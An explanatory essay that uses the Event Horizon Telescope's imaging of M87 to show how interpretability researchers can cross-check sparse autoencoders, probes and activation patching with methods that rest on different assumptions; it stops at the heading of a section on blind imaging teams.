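# Checking interpretability findings with independent methods: what the Event Horizon Telescope's imaging suggests

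## Why black hole images and explanations of neural networks both need added assumptions

The Event Horizon Telescope (EHT) is a network of radio observatories, thousands of kilometres apart, that record the same object at the same time. Astronomers combine the recordings so that the network works like one telescope nearly as wide as the Earth. In April 2019 the EHT collaboration published the first image of a black hole's shadow, the dark patch inside a ring of glowing gas at the centre of the galaxy M87. There were too few recordings to determine a single image, so the collaboration made the image many times, using several methods and teams who could not see one another's work, and trusted the features that appeared repeatedly.

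Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a field of AI research, face a similar difficulty. They try to find out how a trained neural network produces its outputs. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers set by an automatic training process. Researchers can read all of those numbers, but they have to infer what the numbers mean. Their methods give an answer only because the researchers make some assumptions in advance, as astronomers do when they make an image from a few radio recordings. How much of the astronomers' procedure interpretability researchers could borrow depends first on how alike the two problems are.

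### What a pair of telescopes measures

A camera records the brightness of each point in a scene. A pair of radio telescopes records nothing of the kind. Each telescope stores the radio wave that reaches it, and a computer then correlates the two recordings, which yields one complex number: an amplitude and a phase. Astronomers call this number a visibility. The Event Horizon Telescope Collaboration (2019), in *First M87 Event Horizon Telescope Results. IV*, gives the ideal relation between a visibility and the sky:

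$$V(u,v) = \iint B(x,y)\,\bigl[\cos 2\pi(ux+vy) - i\,\sin 2\pi(ux+vy)\bigr]\,dx\,dy$$

Here $B(x,y)$ is the brightness of the sky at position $(x,y)$, and $u$ and $v$ give the separation of the two telescopes as seen from the source, measured in wavelengths. The formula is a Fourier transform, which rewrites a picture as a sum of striped patterns, each with its own spacing and direction. Each visibility gives the strength and offset of one pattern. The farther apart the telescopes are, the finer the stripes they measure. With the visibility for every $(u,v)$, we could add up the stripes and recover the picture exactly.

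Finer stripes carry finer detail, so the longest separation between telescopes sets the resolution, which is roughly the wavelength divided by that separation. The EHT observes at a wavelength of 1.3 millimetres. Dividing that by the Earth's diameter, about 12,700 kilometres, gives about 21 microarcseconds. (A microarcsecond is a millionth of an arcsecond, which is 1/3,600 of a degree.) The collaboration gives a figure of about 20. The philosophers of science Doboszewski and Elder (2024), in *Robustness and the Event Horizon Telescope*, compare this to making out an orange on the Moon.

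In 2017 the EHT had high resolution but sparse coverage. It had eight stations that April, but M87 never rises at the South Pole, which left seven stations at five sites, in Chile, Hawaii, Arizona, Mexico and Spain. They observed M87 on four nights, 5, 6, 10 and 11 April. Two of the seven stations stood near each other in Chile and another two in Hawaii, so for fine structure the array amounted to ten pairs of sites. The Earth's rotation adds coverage because it changes each pair's separation as seen from M87, so the pair traces part of an ellipse in the $(u,v)$ plane instead of staying on one point. On three of the nights the stations made between 18 and 25 scans, each a few minutes long, but on 10 April they made only seven. A plot of the coverage shows a few thin arcs with nothing between them. The coverage also has a large gap in scale. The distances between sites correspond to stripe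 spacings of 25 to 170 microarcseconds, and the next broader stripes, measured by neighbouring telescopes at one site, are about a thousand times as wide or more.

Each station also adds its own error to the phases it records. Astronomers cancel these errors by adding the phases around a triangle of three stations. Station 2's error enters the pair 1–2 with one sign and the pair 2–3 with the opposite sign, so it cancels in the sum, as do the other two stations' errors. The sum is called a closure phase. A ratio of four amplitudes removes station errors in amplitude in a similar way. These closure quantities are more reliable than raw visibilities, but there are fewer of them. Five sites give ten phases but only six independent closure phases.

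### Many images for one set of measurements

If an image fits every visibility, adding a faint pattern made only of stripes that no pair of telescopes sampled gives a new image that fits exactly as well. There is no end to such patterns. Feng, Bouman and Freeman (2024) note in *Event-horizon-scale Imaging of M87\*, under Different Assumptions via Deep Generative Image Priors* that infinitely many images would agree with a given set of measurements, many of them implausible. An imaging method therefore needs a prior, which is an assumption added to the data to choose one answer among the many that fit.

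The same three researchers showed how much a prior can change an image. They kept the M87 data and the imaging method fixed and learned each prior from a different collection of pictures: photographs of everyday things such as aeroplanes and dogs, two sets of simulations of gas around black holes, and celebrity faces. They included the faces to show what happens under a strong and probably wrong assumption. All four priors gave images that fit the data, and the images look strikingly different, although they share a ring that is brighter on one side.

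The EHT used two families of imaging methods, each with its own assumptions. CLEAN builds a picture out of point sources, while regularised maximum likelihood balances fit to the data against properties such as smoothness. Two other common constraints are that brightness is never negative and that the whole source lies inside a small window of sky. The Event Horizon Telescope Collaboration warns that a badly chosen window can produce false structure in the image. Such features are called artefacts because they come from the method and not from the thing under study.

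Astronomers could catch artefacts in a picture of a more familiar object by comparing it with an older picture, but M87 had none at this scale. Observing runs in 2009 and 2012, with three sites, had detected a compact source about 40 microarcseconds across, but had too few baselines to produce an image. Theory predicted a shadow between 19 and 38 microarcseconds wide, so the analysts knew in advance what a success would look like. No rival group could repeat the observation, because no other instrument could image a black hole's shadow. Doboszewski and Elder argue that with one instrument and hardly any targets, confidence has to come from varying the analysis of the one data set there is. In a later paper, *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), they warn that unless someone controls the bias that the added assumptions bring, the image may only confirm what the modellers already believed.

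### What an interpretability finding claims

A language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT and Claude, turns text into lists of numbers and passes them through layers, each of which computes new lists from the old. The numbers a layer produces for a given text are called its activations. Researchers who have the model can record all of them with almost no noise, whereas astronomers have to work with data that contain gaps and noise.

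Single numbers in these lists rarely represent just one concept. A unit may respond strongly to several unrelated concepts. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes the leading explanation, the superposition hypothesis: a network represents more features than it has numbers by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap a little. The survey stresses that this remains a hypothesis for large language models. Four tools come up constantly in work on this problem.

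A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. If $h$ is the activation, $D$ the dictionary and $z$ the list of amounts, then $h \approx Dz$, with most entries of $z$ at zero. In the standard version, training searches for the dictionary and amounts that minimise

$$\|h - Dz\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

The first term measures how far the sum is from the real activation. The second adds a penalty for every amount above zero, and $\lambda$ sets the size of that penalty. A term like the second, which favours answers with a preferred property, is called a regulariser. Regularised maximum likelihood in astronomy minimises an expression with the same two parts. Each entry in the dictionary is called a latent, and researchers often interpret a latent as a concept that the model uses, after looking at the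 texts on which it is most active.

A probe is a simpler method. The researcher picks a property in advance, such as whether a word is a noun, and trains a small classifier to predict it from the model's activations. If the classifier succeeds, the activations contain information about that property, but the model may not use it.

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that, according to the researcher, carries out a given behaviour. One well-studied circuit continues repeated sequences, so after A B C A B it predicts C. In a small two-layer model, one component copies information about each item to the next position, so the position of C includes information about the B before it. A second component uses that information to find C.

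Activation patching tests such claims. The researcher runs the model on one input, replaces a chosen internal activation with the one from another input, and lets the computation continue. If the model was completing a sentence about the Eiffel Tower, and an activation from a sentence about the Colosseum makes it answer "Rome", then that activation carried some information about the location. The size of the change in the output measures the causal effect.

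Researchers use these tools to find mechanistic explanations, which *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) divides into a "what" and a "where". The "what" is a simple algorithm, and the "where" is the parts of the network that carry out its steps. In the paper's example of a network that recognises rectangles, some parts detect edges, others detect right angles, and a last part checks that there are four right angles. Such an explanation is a claim about the network's hidden structure, so it could be false even if every prediction the researcher tested came out right.

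### Rival explanations of one small network

Méloux and colleagues tested whether the usual criteria in interpretability pick out a single explanation. They chose a task small enough for exhaustive search, the logic function XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute it perfectly. They then searched for explanations in two ways, starting either from parts of the network or from candidate algorithms.

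They started with the "where" by running every possible subnetwork on its own. Eighty-five reproduced XOR without an error. For each of these, they asked which logic gates its neurons could be computing, given their activations, and found about 536 complete readings on average, or 45,543 in all. They also tried starting with the "what". They took two candidate algorithms from the 56 formulas for XOR they had enumerated and searched the network for places where each might sit. A placement passed their causal test only if changing a step of the algorithm and changing the matching neurons had the same effect in every case. They found 159 placements that passed, including at least one for each algorithm.

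The size of these totals matters less than it seems, because two circuits count as different even if they differ by a single connection. It matters more that both algorithms passed the strictest available test, since they are different accounts of how the network gets from input to output. Choosing the simplest explanation did not help much either, because sparsity could not single one out in these experiments.

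When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings per network rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training the network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates, presumably because the network then had less spare capacity. The researchers also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a somewhat larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Nobody can enumerate the circuits of a large language model, so how far the result extends is uncertain.

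*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) traces this kind of ambiguity to two sources. In underspecification, several explanations fit the observations. The paper attributes the problems with probes and SAEs mainly to this source, and the remedy is to add assumptions that restrict which explanations count. In overdetermination, the network contains several pathways that can each produce the behaviour on their own, and the remedy is to intervene on the network in more targeted ways. Black hole imaging resembles the underspecified case.

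For an SAE, the restriction comes partly from its design. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) shows that the form of the encoder, the part that decides which latents switch on, limits the shapes of the regions in activation space that a latent can respond to. The latents can therefore each match one concept only if the concepts have regions of those shapes. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that an SAE can still return a reconstruction when the features violate its assumptions, and that a wider dictionary supplies more candidate directions without showing that they are the model's own. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reviews research in which SAEs produced seemingly meaningful latents even from networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Such latents are artefacts if anyone takes them for learned concepts.

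### One measurement and two unknowns

A sum small enough for the back of an envelope has the same difficulty. There are two unknown quantities, $x$ and $y$, neither of them negative, and a single measurement:

$$2x + y = 2$$

The measurement rules out (1, 1), for instance, which would have given 3, and it limits $x$ to the range from 0 to 1 and $y$ to the range from 0 to 2. But every point on the line from (1, 0) to (0, 2) fits the measurement perfectly, so a method that has to return one answer needs some other basis for selecting it.

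One method might choose the point with the smallest sum, $x + y$. Since $y = 2 - 2x$, the sum equals $2 - x$, which is smallest when $x$ is as large as it can be, so the answer is (1, 0). Another method might choose the smallest sum of squares, $x^2 + y^2$. Substituting for $y$ gives $5x^2 - 8x + 4$, which has its minimum at $x = 0.8$, so the answer is (0.8, 0.4). Both answers fit the measurement exactly.

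The two methods give different answers about whether $y$ is zero, so a careful analyst would not say whether it is. Both make $x$ larger than $y$, but the measurement does not establish this, because (0, 2) fits equally well and has $y$ larger. The same analyst might still report it as a finding because the methods agree. They agree because both favour small values and weight $x$ and $y$ equally. Since the measurement counts $x$ twice, they can reach 2 with smaller values by relying more on $x$. A third method that gave $x$ three times the weight of $y$, minimising $3x + y$, would return (0, 2).

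Repeating the measurement would not determine $x$ and $y$. A thousand more readings of $2x + y$ would give the 2 to more decimal places, but every point on the line would still be possible. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) makes the general point that when incompatible accounts of something hidden imply the same observations, even perfect knowledge of those observations is not enough to choose among them. A different measurement would help. If someone also found that $x + y = 1.2$, only (0.8, 0.4) would fit both measurements.

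The example is a small version of the problem an SAE solves. The activation $h$ is the single number 2, the dictionary $D$ is the pair (2, 1), and the amounts $z$ are $x$ and $y$. Minimising $x + y$ corresponds to the SAE's second term, and typically drives one of the unknowns to zero. In a working SAE, each activation contains many numbers, and there are several times as many unknown amounts.

An added assumption, such as that most values are zero, can make an otherwise unsolvable problem solvable if it is true of the object. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) compared superposition with compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing that recovers a long list of mostly zero values from a short list of measurements. This recovery works when the values are in fact sparse and the measurements mix them in a suitable way.

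It is doubtful that neural networks meet the conditions. Compressed sensing assumes the mixing is known, but a researcher using an SAE has to learn both the dictionary and how much of each direction is present, as *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) notes. Classical results on dictionary learning guarantee a unique answer when the dictionary's directions are different enough from one another. Barez and colleagues think that directions too close together are probably unavoidable in large language models. They advise researchers to present an SAE's latents as one valid approximate decomposition among several.

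Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, question the assumptions. Some networks represent some concepts in ways that no single direction captures, and a sparser description is not always easier to interpret. For example, an SAE can use fewer active latents by learning one for "begins with e, except elephant" and another for "elephant". The result is sparser than with a general "begins with e" latent, but it is a worse account of how the model represents spelling.

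The parts of the two problems pair off as follows, though the comparison is an argument from similar structure and not an established result.

| Part | Black hole imaging | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Visibilities from ten pairs of sites, with noise and station errors | Activations, and the changes in output that follow interventions |
| Hidden object | The brightness of the sky around the black hole | The features and mechanisms by which the network computes |
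| Prior | Brightness is never negative; the source is small; the image is smooth or mostly dark | Features are directions; few are active at once; a small circuit does the work |
| Artefact | False structure from a badly chosen window of sky | A "concept" that an SAE finds in a network with random weights |

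## Choosing methods that make different assumptions

In the equation $2x + y = 2$, both methods made $x$ larger than $y$ because both favoured small values. To avoid agreement that comes from a shared assumption, an analyst has to know what each method assumes before comparing the answers. The EHT collaboration published its imaging methods in enough detail for outsiders to identify those assumptions.

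### CLEAN builds an image from points

CLEAN dates from the 1970s and is still the standard imaging method in radio astronomy. It starts by making a crude picture called the dirty image. The software assigns zero to every visibility that no pair of telescopes measured, then adds up the striped patterns for the rest. A single point of light appears in the dirty image as a bright spot surrounded by ripples. This pattern, called the dirty beam, depends only on which stripes the telescopes sampled, so astronomers can calculate it without knowing anything about the source.

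The next step rests on the assumption that the sky consists of separate points. Take a row of five pixels and a dirty beam with a value of 1 at its centre, 0.4 two pixels away on either side, and 0 elsewhere. If the sky has a point of brightness 10 in the third pixel and one of brightness 5 in the fifth, the dirty image is

$$4,\ 0,\ 12,\ 0,\ 9$$

The 4 is all ripple, and the 12 and the 9 each include some ripple from the other point. CLEAN finds the brightest pixel, records a faint point there, subtracts a faint copy of the beam centred on it, and repeats. It picks the third pixel until it has removed 5 units there. The third and fifth pixels are then equal at 7, and CLEAN alternates between them until nothing remains. By then it has correctly recorded 10 in the third pixel and 5 in the fifth. The subtractions have also removed the 4 from the first pixel, where CLEAN never recorded a point.

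Real data contain noise, so the remainder never reaches zero and the astronomer has to choose when to stop. The astronomer also marks out a window, and the algorithm looks for points only inside it. Doboszewski and Elder mention a typical artefact of the method, which is false structure at regular intervals that match the spacing of the subtracted regions.

A list of points shows much finer detail than the telescopes can resolve. CLEAN's last step therefore blurs each point into a smooth spot, called the restoring beam, about as wide as the finest detail the array can resolve. The EHT used a round beam 20 microarcseconds wide. Because the blurred picture that readers see does not fit the measured amplitudes, the Event Horizon Telescope Collaboration used the unblurred points, which do fit, when it compared CLEAN's results with the data.

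All this works only if the visibilities are accurate, and the EHT's contained large errors from individual stations. Apart from random noise, the recorded visibility for stations $i$ and $j$ is approximately

$$V_{ij} \approx g_i\, g_j^{*}\, \mathcal{V}_{ij}$$

where $\mathcal{V}_{ij}$ is the true visibility and $g_i$ and $g_j$ are complex numbers, called gains, that describe each station's error. (The star reverses the sign of the phase.) Self-calibration estimates the gains from the image itself. The software calculates the visibilities that the current image would produce, finds the gains that bring the recorded data closest to them, corrects the data, and runs CLEAN again. The EHT's script repeated this loop many times, at first with one set of amplitude corrections for the whole night and in the end with a new set every ten seconds.

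Self-calibration is partly circular. If an early image contains a false feature, the corrections pull the data towards it, and the next image is more likely to contain it too. But the corrections are limited. Five sites provide ten amplitudes at any moment, and self-calibration can adjust only five amplitude gains. It cannot change the closure quantities, because station errors cancel in them, so the collaboration used closure phases and closure amplitudes to judge how well its images fit the data.

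### Regularised maximum likelihood adjusts a grid of pixels

RML works in the opposite direction. It starts with a trial picture made of pixels, calculates the measurements that this picture would produce, and changes the pixels to improve the match. The search is for the image $I$ with the lowest value of

$$J(I) = \sum_{D} \alpha_D\, \chi_D^2(I) \;-\; \sum_{R} \beta_R\, S_R(I)$$

Each $\chi_D^2$ measures the misfit to one type of data, $D$, such as visibility amplitudes or closure phases. It is the average squared difference between measured and predicted values, in units of the expected noise, so a value near 1 means the picture fits about as well as the noise allows. Each $S_R$ is a regulariser, a term that is higher for pictures with some preferred property. The astronomer chooses the weights $\alpha_D$ and $\beta_R$. If the $\beta_R$ are too large, the search returns a picture that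 has the preferred properties but doesn't fit the data.

The table gives the formulas, without scaling constants, for the four main regularisers the EHT used. $P_i$ is the brightness of pixel $i$ in a reference picture chosen beforehand, and $\Delta_x I$ and $\Delta_y I$ are the differences in brightness between a pixel and its neighbours in the x and y directions. The last three columns give the penalty, $-S$, for three example rows of four pixels, each row with a total brightness of 8. The entropy examples use a reference picture with a brightness of 2 everywhere.

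| Regulariser | $S$ | 0, 0, 4, 4 | 0, 1, 3, 4 | 0, 4, 0, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | $-\sum I_i \log (I_i / P_i)$ | 5.5 | 3.3 | 5.5 |
| $\ell_1$ norm | $-\sum \lvert I_i \rvert$ | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Total variation | $-\sum \sqrt{(\Delta_x I)^2 + (\Delta_y I)^2}$ | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| Total squared variation | $-\sum \left[(\Delta_x I)^2 + (\Delta_y I)^2\right]$ | 16 | 6 | 48 |

Entropy favours pictures whose pixels are close to those of the reference picture. It doesn't depend on which pixels are neighbours, so the first and third rows get the same penalty. In a picture without negative brightness, the $\ell_1$ norm is the total brightness, which is the same for all three rows. It favours sparse pictures by penalising all brightness, so pixels that are not needed to fit the data tend to fall to zero.

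Total variation adds up the changes between neighbouring pixels. A climb from 0 to 4 adds 4 to the total whether it happens in one jump or several, so this regulariser allows sharp edges but penalises the stripes of the third row. Total squared variation adds up the squares of those changes, so it penalises large jumps much more heavily. One jump of 4 adds 16 to the total, while jumps of 1, 2 and 1 add only 6 together, so this regulariser favours smooth edges.

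None of the four terms refers to a ring. The entropy term's reference image was a round Gaussian, a smooth blob that is brightest in the middle, where a ring has its hole. If that term influenced the shape at all, it biased the image away from the ring that theorists expected.

RML also has more freedom than CLEAN in what it fits. CLEAN has to start from a Fourier transform of visibilities, but an astronomer using RML can put closure quantities directly into $J(I)$. For four stations, a closure amplitude is

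$$\frac{|V_{12}|\,|V_{34}|}{|V_{13}|\,|V_{24}|}$$

Each station in a closure amplitude appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator. If station 2 records amplitudes 30 per cent too low, both fall by 30 per cent and the ratio stays the same. Five sites give ten amplitudes but only five independent closure amplitudes, so removing the errors also removes some information. Doubling the brightness of the whole picture doesn't change the closure amplitudes, and shifting it sideways doesn't change the closure phases, so an image made from closure quantities alone has no definite total brightness or position. Position hardly matters for a picture of a ring, but total brightness has to come from elsewhere.

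### The three scripts

In the first round of imaging, astronomers chose their settings by hand. For the second round, the collaboration wrote three scripts to run each method automatically with thousands of combinations of settings. One script used DIFMAP, an established radio astronomy program, to run CLEAN. The other two used eht-imaging and SMILI, RML programs that members of the collaboration developed for the EHT.

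| | DIFMAP | eht-imaging | SMILI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture made of | Points | Pixels | Pixels |
| Data fitted | Visibilities | Amplitudes and closure quantities, then full visibilities as well | Amplitudes and closure quantities, then full visibilities as well |
| Region of sky | A disk 40 to 100 microarcseconds wide, with nothing outside it | A square 128 microarcseconds wide | The same square, with a penalty that grows away from the centre |
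| Regularisers | None | Entropy, $\ell_1$, total variation, total squared variation | Weighted $\ell_1$, total variation, total squared variation |
| First correction of the telescope in Mexico | Against the script's own first image | Against a Gaussian | Against a Gaussian |

The weighted $\ell_1$ norm in SMILI divides each pixel's brightness by that of a round Gaussian, which penalizes brightness more heavily near the edge of the picture. When this term was strong, SMILI's images of M87 were fainter than those from eht-imaging both inside and outside the ring. The eht-imaging script instead blurs its picture between rounds, to keep the search from settling on a poor solution too early, and allows no detail finer than 5 microarcseconds in the final image.

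DIFMAP differs more from the two RML programs than they do from each other. It differs in what it builds the picture from, which data it can use and how it fills the gaps. Because it builds images from points, which contain unlimited fine detail, its images imply stronger signals than the others' at telescope separations longer than any the EHT measured. The two RML programs are separate software, but they search for the same type of object with the same type of optimisation and share two regularisers.

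### What the scripts had in common

Doboszewski and Elder conclude that the three algorithms share only one assumption, the total brightness of the compact region around the black hole. The Event Horizon Telescope Collaboration's own description of the scripts suggests that they share more.

All three did take the compact brightness as an input, because of the gap in the EHT's coverage. Neighbouring telescopes at one site measured about 1.2 janskys (a unit of radio brightness), but that figure includes light from M87's jet of gas. The distant pairs detected only the compact source and could not measure its total directly. From the EHT data and observations at longer wavelengths, the collaboration estimated the total at between 0.56 and 0.82 janskys. DIFMAP tried values from 0.5 to 0.8, and the other two from 0.4 to 0.8. Varying a shared assumption shows which results depend on it. As the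 assumed brightness increased, the ring's diameter changed little, but the brightness at its centre rose steeply.

All three scripts also restricted the field of view, which the collaboration calls a strong constraint. DIFMAP used a hard edge, SMILI a soft one and eht-imaging a fairly loose one. The DIFMAP script also centred its window on the structure found in the first round of imaging, so it did not start completely fresh. However, the window was a full disk, so CLEAN could still put points in the middle.

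The collaboration argues that it would have noticed any bright, compact sources outside the field of view, because they would have made the visibilities vary over the night in ways that no image of the small region could reproduce. This check does not work for faint, extended light. None of the images shows the jet, although it is prominent at longer wavelengths, and the scripts also missed the jet when the collaboration ran them on invented sources that included one. All three methods produced images in which the surroundings of the ring were dark, but their agreement was no evidence that the jet was absent, because the array had too few short separations to detect a faint jet and the scripts left little or no room for one in the image.

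The other strong constraint the collaboration names is positivity, the rule that brightness is never negative. The collaboration made one eht-imaging picture with all four regularisers switched off, leaving only positivity and the field of view to constrain the image. CLEAN, however, generally allows negative points, which can undo earlier subtractions that took too much, and the collaboration does not list positivity among the DIFMAP script's rules. So the three methods probably did not all share this constraint.

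The two RML scripts shared an assumption about the Large Millimeter Telescope in Mexico, the station with the least reliable calibration. It observed M87 in the evening, when the heat of the day still distorted its dish, and some of its amplitudes needed correcting by a factor of about six. Before imaging, both scripts adjusted this telescope's amplitudes to match a Gaussian blob, using only data from its pairing with the telescope in Arizona. In eht-imaging, the blob was 60 microarcseconds wide with a brightness of 0.6 janskys.

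Calibrating the data against an invented blob was reasonable for this one pair of telescopes. The stripes that the pair measures are 139 to 166 microarcseconds wide, too broad to distinguish a blob from a ring of similar size. The pair is sensitive mainly to the source's size and brightness. The blob would give an amplitude of about 0.37 janskys on this pair, according to the formula for a Gaussian. The collaboration had also estimated the true amplitude by comparing the Mexican and Arizonan telescopes at times when each had nearly the same separation from the one in Spain, and it got values between 0.35 and 0.41 janskys on the four nights. But if the blob's size or brightness had been badly wrong, both RML scripts would have started from the same mistake.

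The three scripts also shared some elements outside the imaging itself. They all worked from the same observations, which had been through the same earlier processing. But eht-imaging combined the two recorded frequency bands, while SMILI and the published DIFMAP images used only the lower one. None of the scripts discarded measurements as faulty, and all three relied on self-calibration.

Doboszewski and Elder may have had in mind a narrower list, of only the physical values that a user enters into the algorithms. They also argue that CLEAN and RML are very unlikely to share a numerical quirk, and this argument holds up well because the two methods have so little mathematics in common. But on their own account of robustness, overlapping assumptions of any kind can make results agree for the wrong reason, and the two methods' assumptions about field of view and self-calibration overlap.

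### What the encoder of an SAE can detect

The same audit works for interpretability, starting with the SAE. Its dictionary $D$ and penalty, now written $R(z)$, appeared above, and the full version adds the encoder, which calculates the amounts $z$ from an activation $h$:

$$\min_{D,\,W,\,b}\ \sum_h \|h - Dz\|^2 + \lambda R(z), \qquad z = g(W^{\top} h + b)$$

The encoder has no counterpart in RML. An imaging program can spend thousands of steps searching for the best picture of one source, but an SAE has to calculate the amounts for each activation in a single step, multiplying the activation by $W$, adding $b$ and applying a simple function $g$.

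*Projecting Assumptions* works out which concepts three common designs can pick out in this way. The ReLU design sets negative numbers to zero and penalizes the sum of the amounts, as in the previous section. JumpReLU also sets small positive numbers to zero, but penalizes the number of active latents. TopK keeps the $k$ largest numbers and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty.

In the first two designs, each latent switches on when one weighted sum passes a threshold, so it is on to one side of a flat boundary and off on the other. It can match a concept exactly only if a flat boundary can separate that concept from all the others. If the activations for one concept form a cluster near the centre, with other clusters all around it, no such boundary exists. In TopK, only the $k$ latents with the largest values stay on, so each latent's active region has a more flexible shape, like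 a wedge spreading out from a point. TopK can separate concepts that lie in different directions, but it uses the same number of latents for a simple concept as for a complicated one.

Real models contain concepts that break these rules. Earlier research cited in the paper found that some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions, while a concept such as truth may need only one. Other researchers found features that depend on an activation's size as well as its direction.

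The paper's experiments test both weaknesses on synthetic data. In the first, the researchers made clusters of points in two dimensions, only some of which a straight line could separate from the rest. They scored each latent from 0 to 1, where 1 meant it was active on every point of one cluster and on nothing else. ReLU and JumpReLU scored 1 on a separable cluster but never more than 0.5 on an inseparable one. TopK, which in theory should have done better, did rather poorly on both.

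The second experiment used five clusters in a 128-dimensional space, occupying 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK captured at least 80 per cent of the variation in a cluster only when $k$ was larger than the number of dimensions the cluster occupied, so no small $k$ worked for all five. ReLU and JumpReLU used more latents for the higher-dimensional clusters and described nearly all of them well.

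The same pattern appeared in a small language model that the researchers trained on sentences from an artificial grammar, where different parts of speech needed different values of $k$. They also designed an SAE, SpaDE, which switches on latents according to the distance between an activation and a set of learned landmarks. It scored 1 on both types of cluster in the first experiment, but this is less impressive than it looks because the researchers built it to handle the two properties that their data were meant to test. SpaDE also relies on the assumption that concepts lie far apart, and it sometimes split one cluster into two. The failures of the older designs are better evidence because they follow from the mathematics and appeared where the researchers had predicted, except for TopK's poor result in the first experiment.

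These SAEs have different encoders, but they all assume that an activation can be rebuilt as $Dz$, a sum of fixed entries from a dictionary. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) examines how such a sum can represent a concept that lies on a curved surface, or manifold, such as the circle of weekdays. It distinguishes two ways to capture the circle. The entries can act as directions, with a small group of them spanning the flat plane that contains the circle, or as points spaced around the circle like the numbers on a clock face. The two dictionaries would look quite different, but in either case a researcher who read one latent at a time might not notice that the weekdays form a circle.

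### What other interpretability methods assume

Alternatives to SAEs include transcoders, weight analysis, and the probes and activation patching discussed earlier. A transcoder is similar to an SAE in that it uses a few active latents, but it predicts a layer's output from the layer's input instead of rebuilding an activation from itself. It therefore describes what the layer does to its input. Weight analysis studies the model's fixed parameters and can be done without running the model on any text. For example, researchers can multiply the matrices along a path through the network to find which input words raise the probability of which output words.

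| Method | Main assumption | What happens if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | An activation is a sum of a few directions | Latents split or merge the model's concepts |
| Transcoder | A layer's work consists of a few simple steps for each input | The researcher gets neat steps that the layer does not perform |
| Linear probe | The property chosen in advance matters to the model and lies along one direction | The probe succeeds on information that the model ignores, or misses a property that is present |
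| Activation patching | The swapped activation leaves the model in a normal state, and no other pathway can take over | The output changes for an irrelevant reason, or fails to change although the activation matters |
| Analysis of weights | The path under study accounts for most of the effect | Parts of the network outside the path change the result |

The assumptions in the middle column differ, but most of the methods in the table also share several others. SAEs, transcoders and linear probes all assume that the model represents concepts as straight directions. Patching does too when the researcher changes an activation only along one direction, often one supplied by an SAE or a probe. Any mistake in that direction then carries over to the patching experiment, which can show that the direction affects the output but not that the researcher's label for it is right. Weight analysis likewise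 stops being independent of SAEs when the researcher uses it to trace connections between SAE latents.

The choice of text is easier to overlook. Suppose a researcher wants to find where a model represents that a sentence is in French, but all the French examples come from newspapers and all the English ones from novels. A probe could learn to detect newspapers. Patching from a French example to an English one would transfer the newspaper style along with the language. An SAE trained on the same texts might have a latent for French newspapers, and the examples that activate it most would all be in French. The three methods would agree because they all used the same texts.

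A third element that methods can share is the language model used to label their results. Large dictionaries contain too many latents for people to read, so researchers often give a language model the texts on which a latent is most active and ask it for a short description. If they use the same language model to label an SAE and a transcoder, the labels may match because the model tends to describe different patterns in the same terms. This resembles the EHT's use of one set of processed recordings, except that here the shared step comes after the analysis.

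### A test for whether two methods really differ

A useful test of whether two methods are independent is to name an assumption that, if false, would make the first method give wrong results but not affect the second, and then to name one that would do the reverse. If nobody can name such an assumption, the second method adds little, even if it has a different name and uses different code.

DIFMAP and the RML programs make different assumptions, so some errors that would distort the images from one would not affect the other. If self-calibration had pulled the amplitudes towards a false image, DIFMAP's image would be wrong too, because DIFMAP can use only visibilities. The RML programs can avoid this problem by fitting only closure quantities. When the Event Horizon Telescope Collaboration tried this, the ring had the same diameter and the same bright side. A badly chosen Gaussian for the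 Mexican telescope would distort the images from both RML scripts in their normal form, but it would not affect DIFMAP, which never used one.

As a pair, eht-imaging and SMILI do worse on the test. Only eht-imaging has an entropy term, but that term and SMILI's weighted $\ell_1$ norm both refer to a round Gaussian. The two scripts also use the same field of view and the same first step for the Mexican telescope. Running both is still worthwhile, because a programming error in one would not affect the other. But together they provide little more evidence against a mistaken assumption about the sky than one would alone.

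Among SAEs, ReLU can serve as a check on TopK, because TopK struggles when a model's concepts occupy very different numbers of dimensions and ReLU does not. It is less certain that TopK can check ReLU, because TopK should have done better with inseparable clusters but barely did in the experiment. Two SAEs of the same design that differ only in their random starting values can't check each other's assumptions, because any false assumption would affect both. Comparing them does show how stable the training is.

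An SAE and a probe make a better pair, at least for some claims. Sharkey and colleagues' example of a latent for "begins with e, except elephant" arises because SAEs are trained to be sparse. Training a probe on words labelled by their first letter creates no such pressure to exclude "elephant". Conversely, a probe can succeed on a category that exists mainly in the researcher's mind, whereas an SAE is trained without the researcher's categories. The pair fails for a concept that lies on a curve, since both methods look for straight directions.

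A linear probe and activation patching make a stronger pair if the researcher swaps whole activations, because that kind of patching does not depend on directions. Replacing the activation for "Tuesday" with the one for "Friday" can change the model's answer whether the weekdays lie on a line, on a circle or in no recognisable pattern, so patching can still work when the probe fails because the weekdays lie on a curve. Patching fails when a second pathway in the network produces the same answer, because the output stays the same and the activation appears not to matter. The probe would still find the information there. To keep the two methods from also relying on the same text, the researcher would have to write a separate set of sentences for each, which takes an afternoon.

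## Keeping the analysts blind to one another

Making an image takes a lot of judgement, for example about CLEAN's window or the weights in RML. Analysts who talk while making these decisions can drift towards the same ones, and their images may then agree regardless of what the sky looks like. The EHT collaboration organised its first round of imaging to prevent this.

### Four teams and seven weeks

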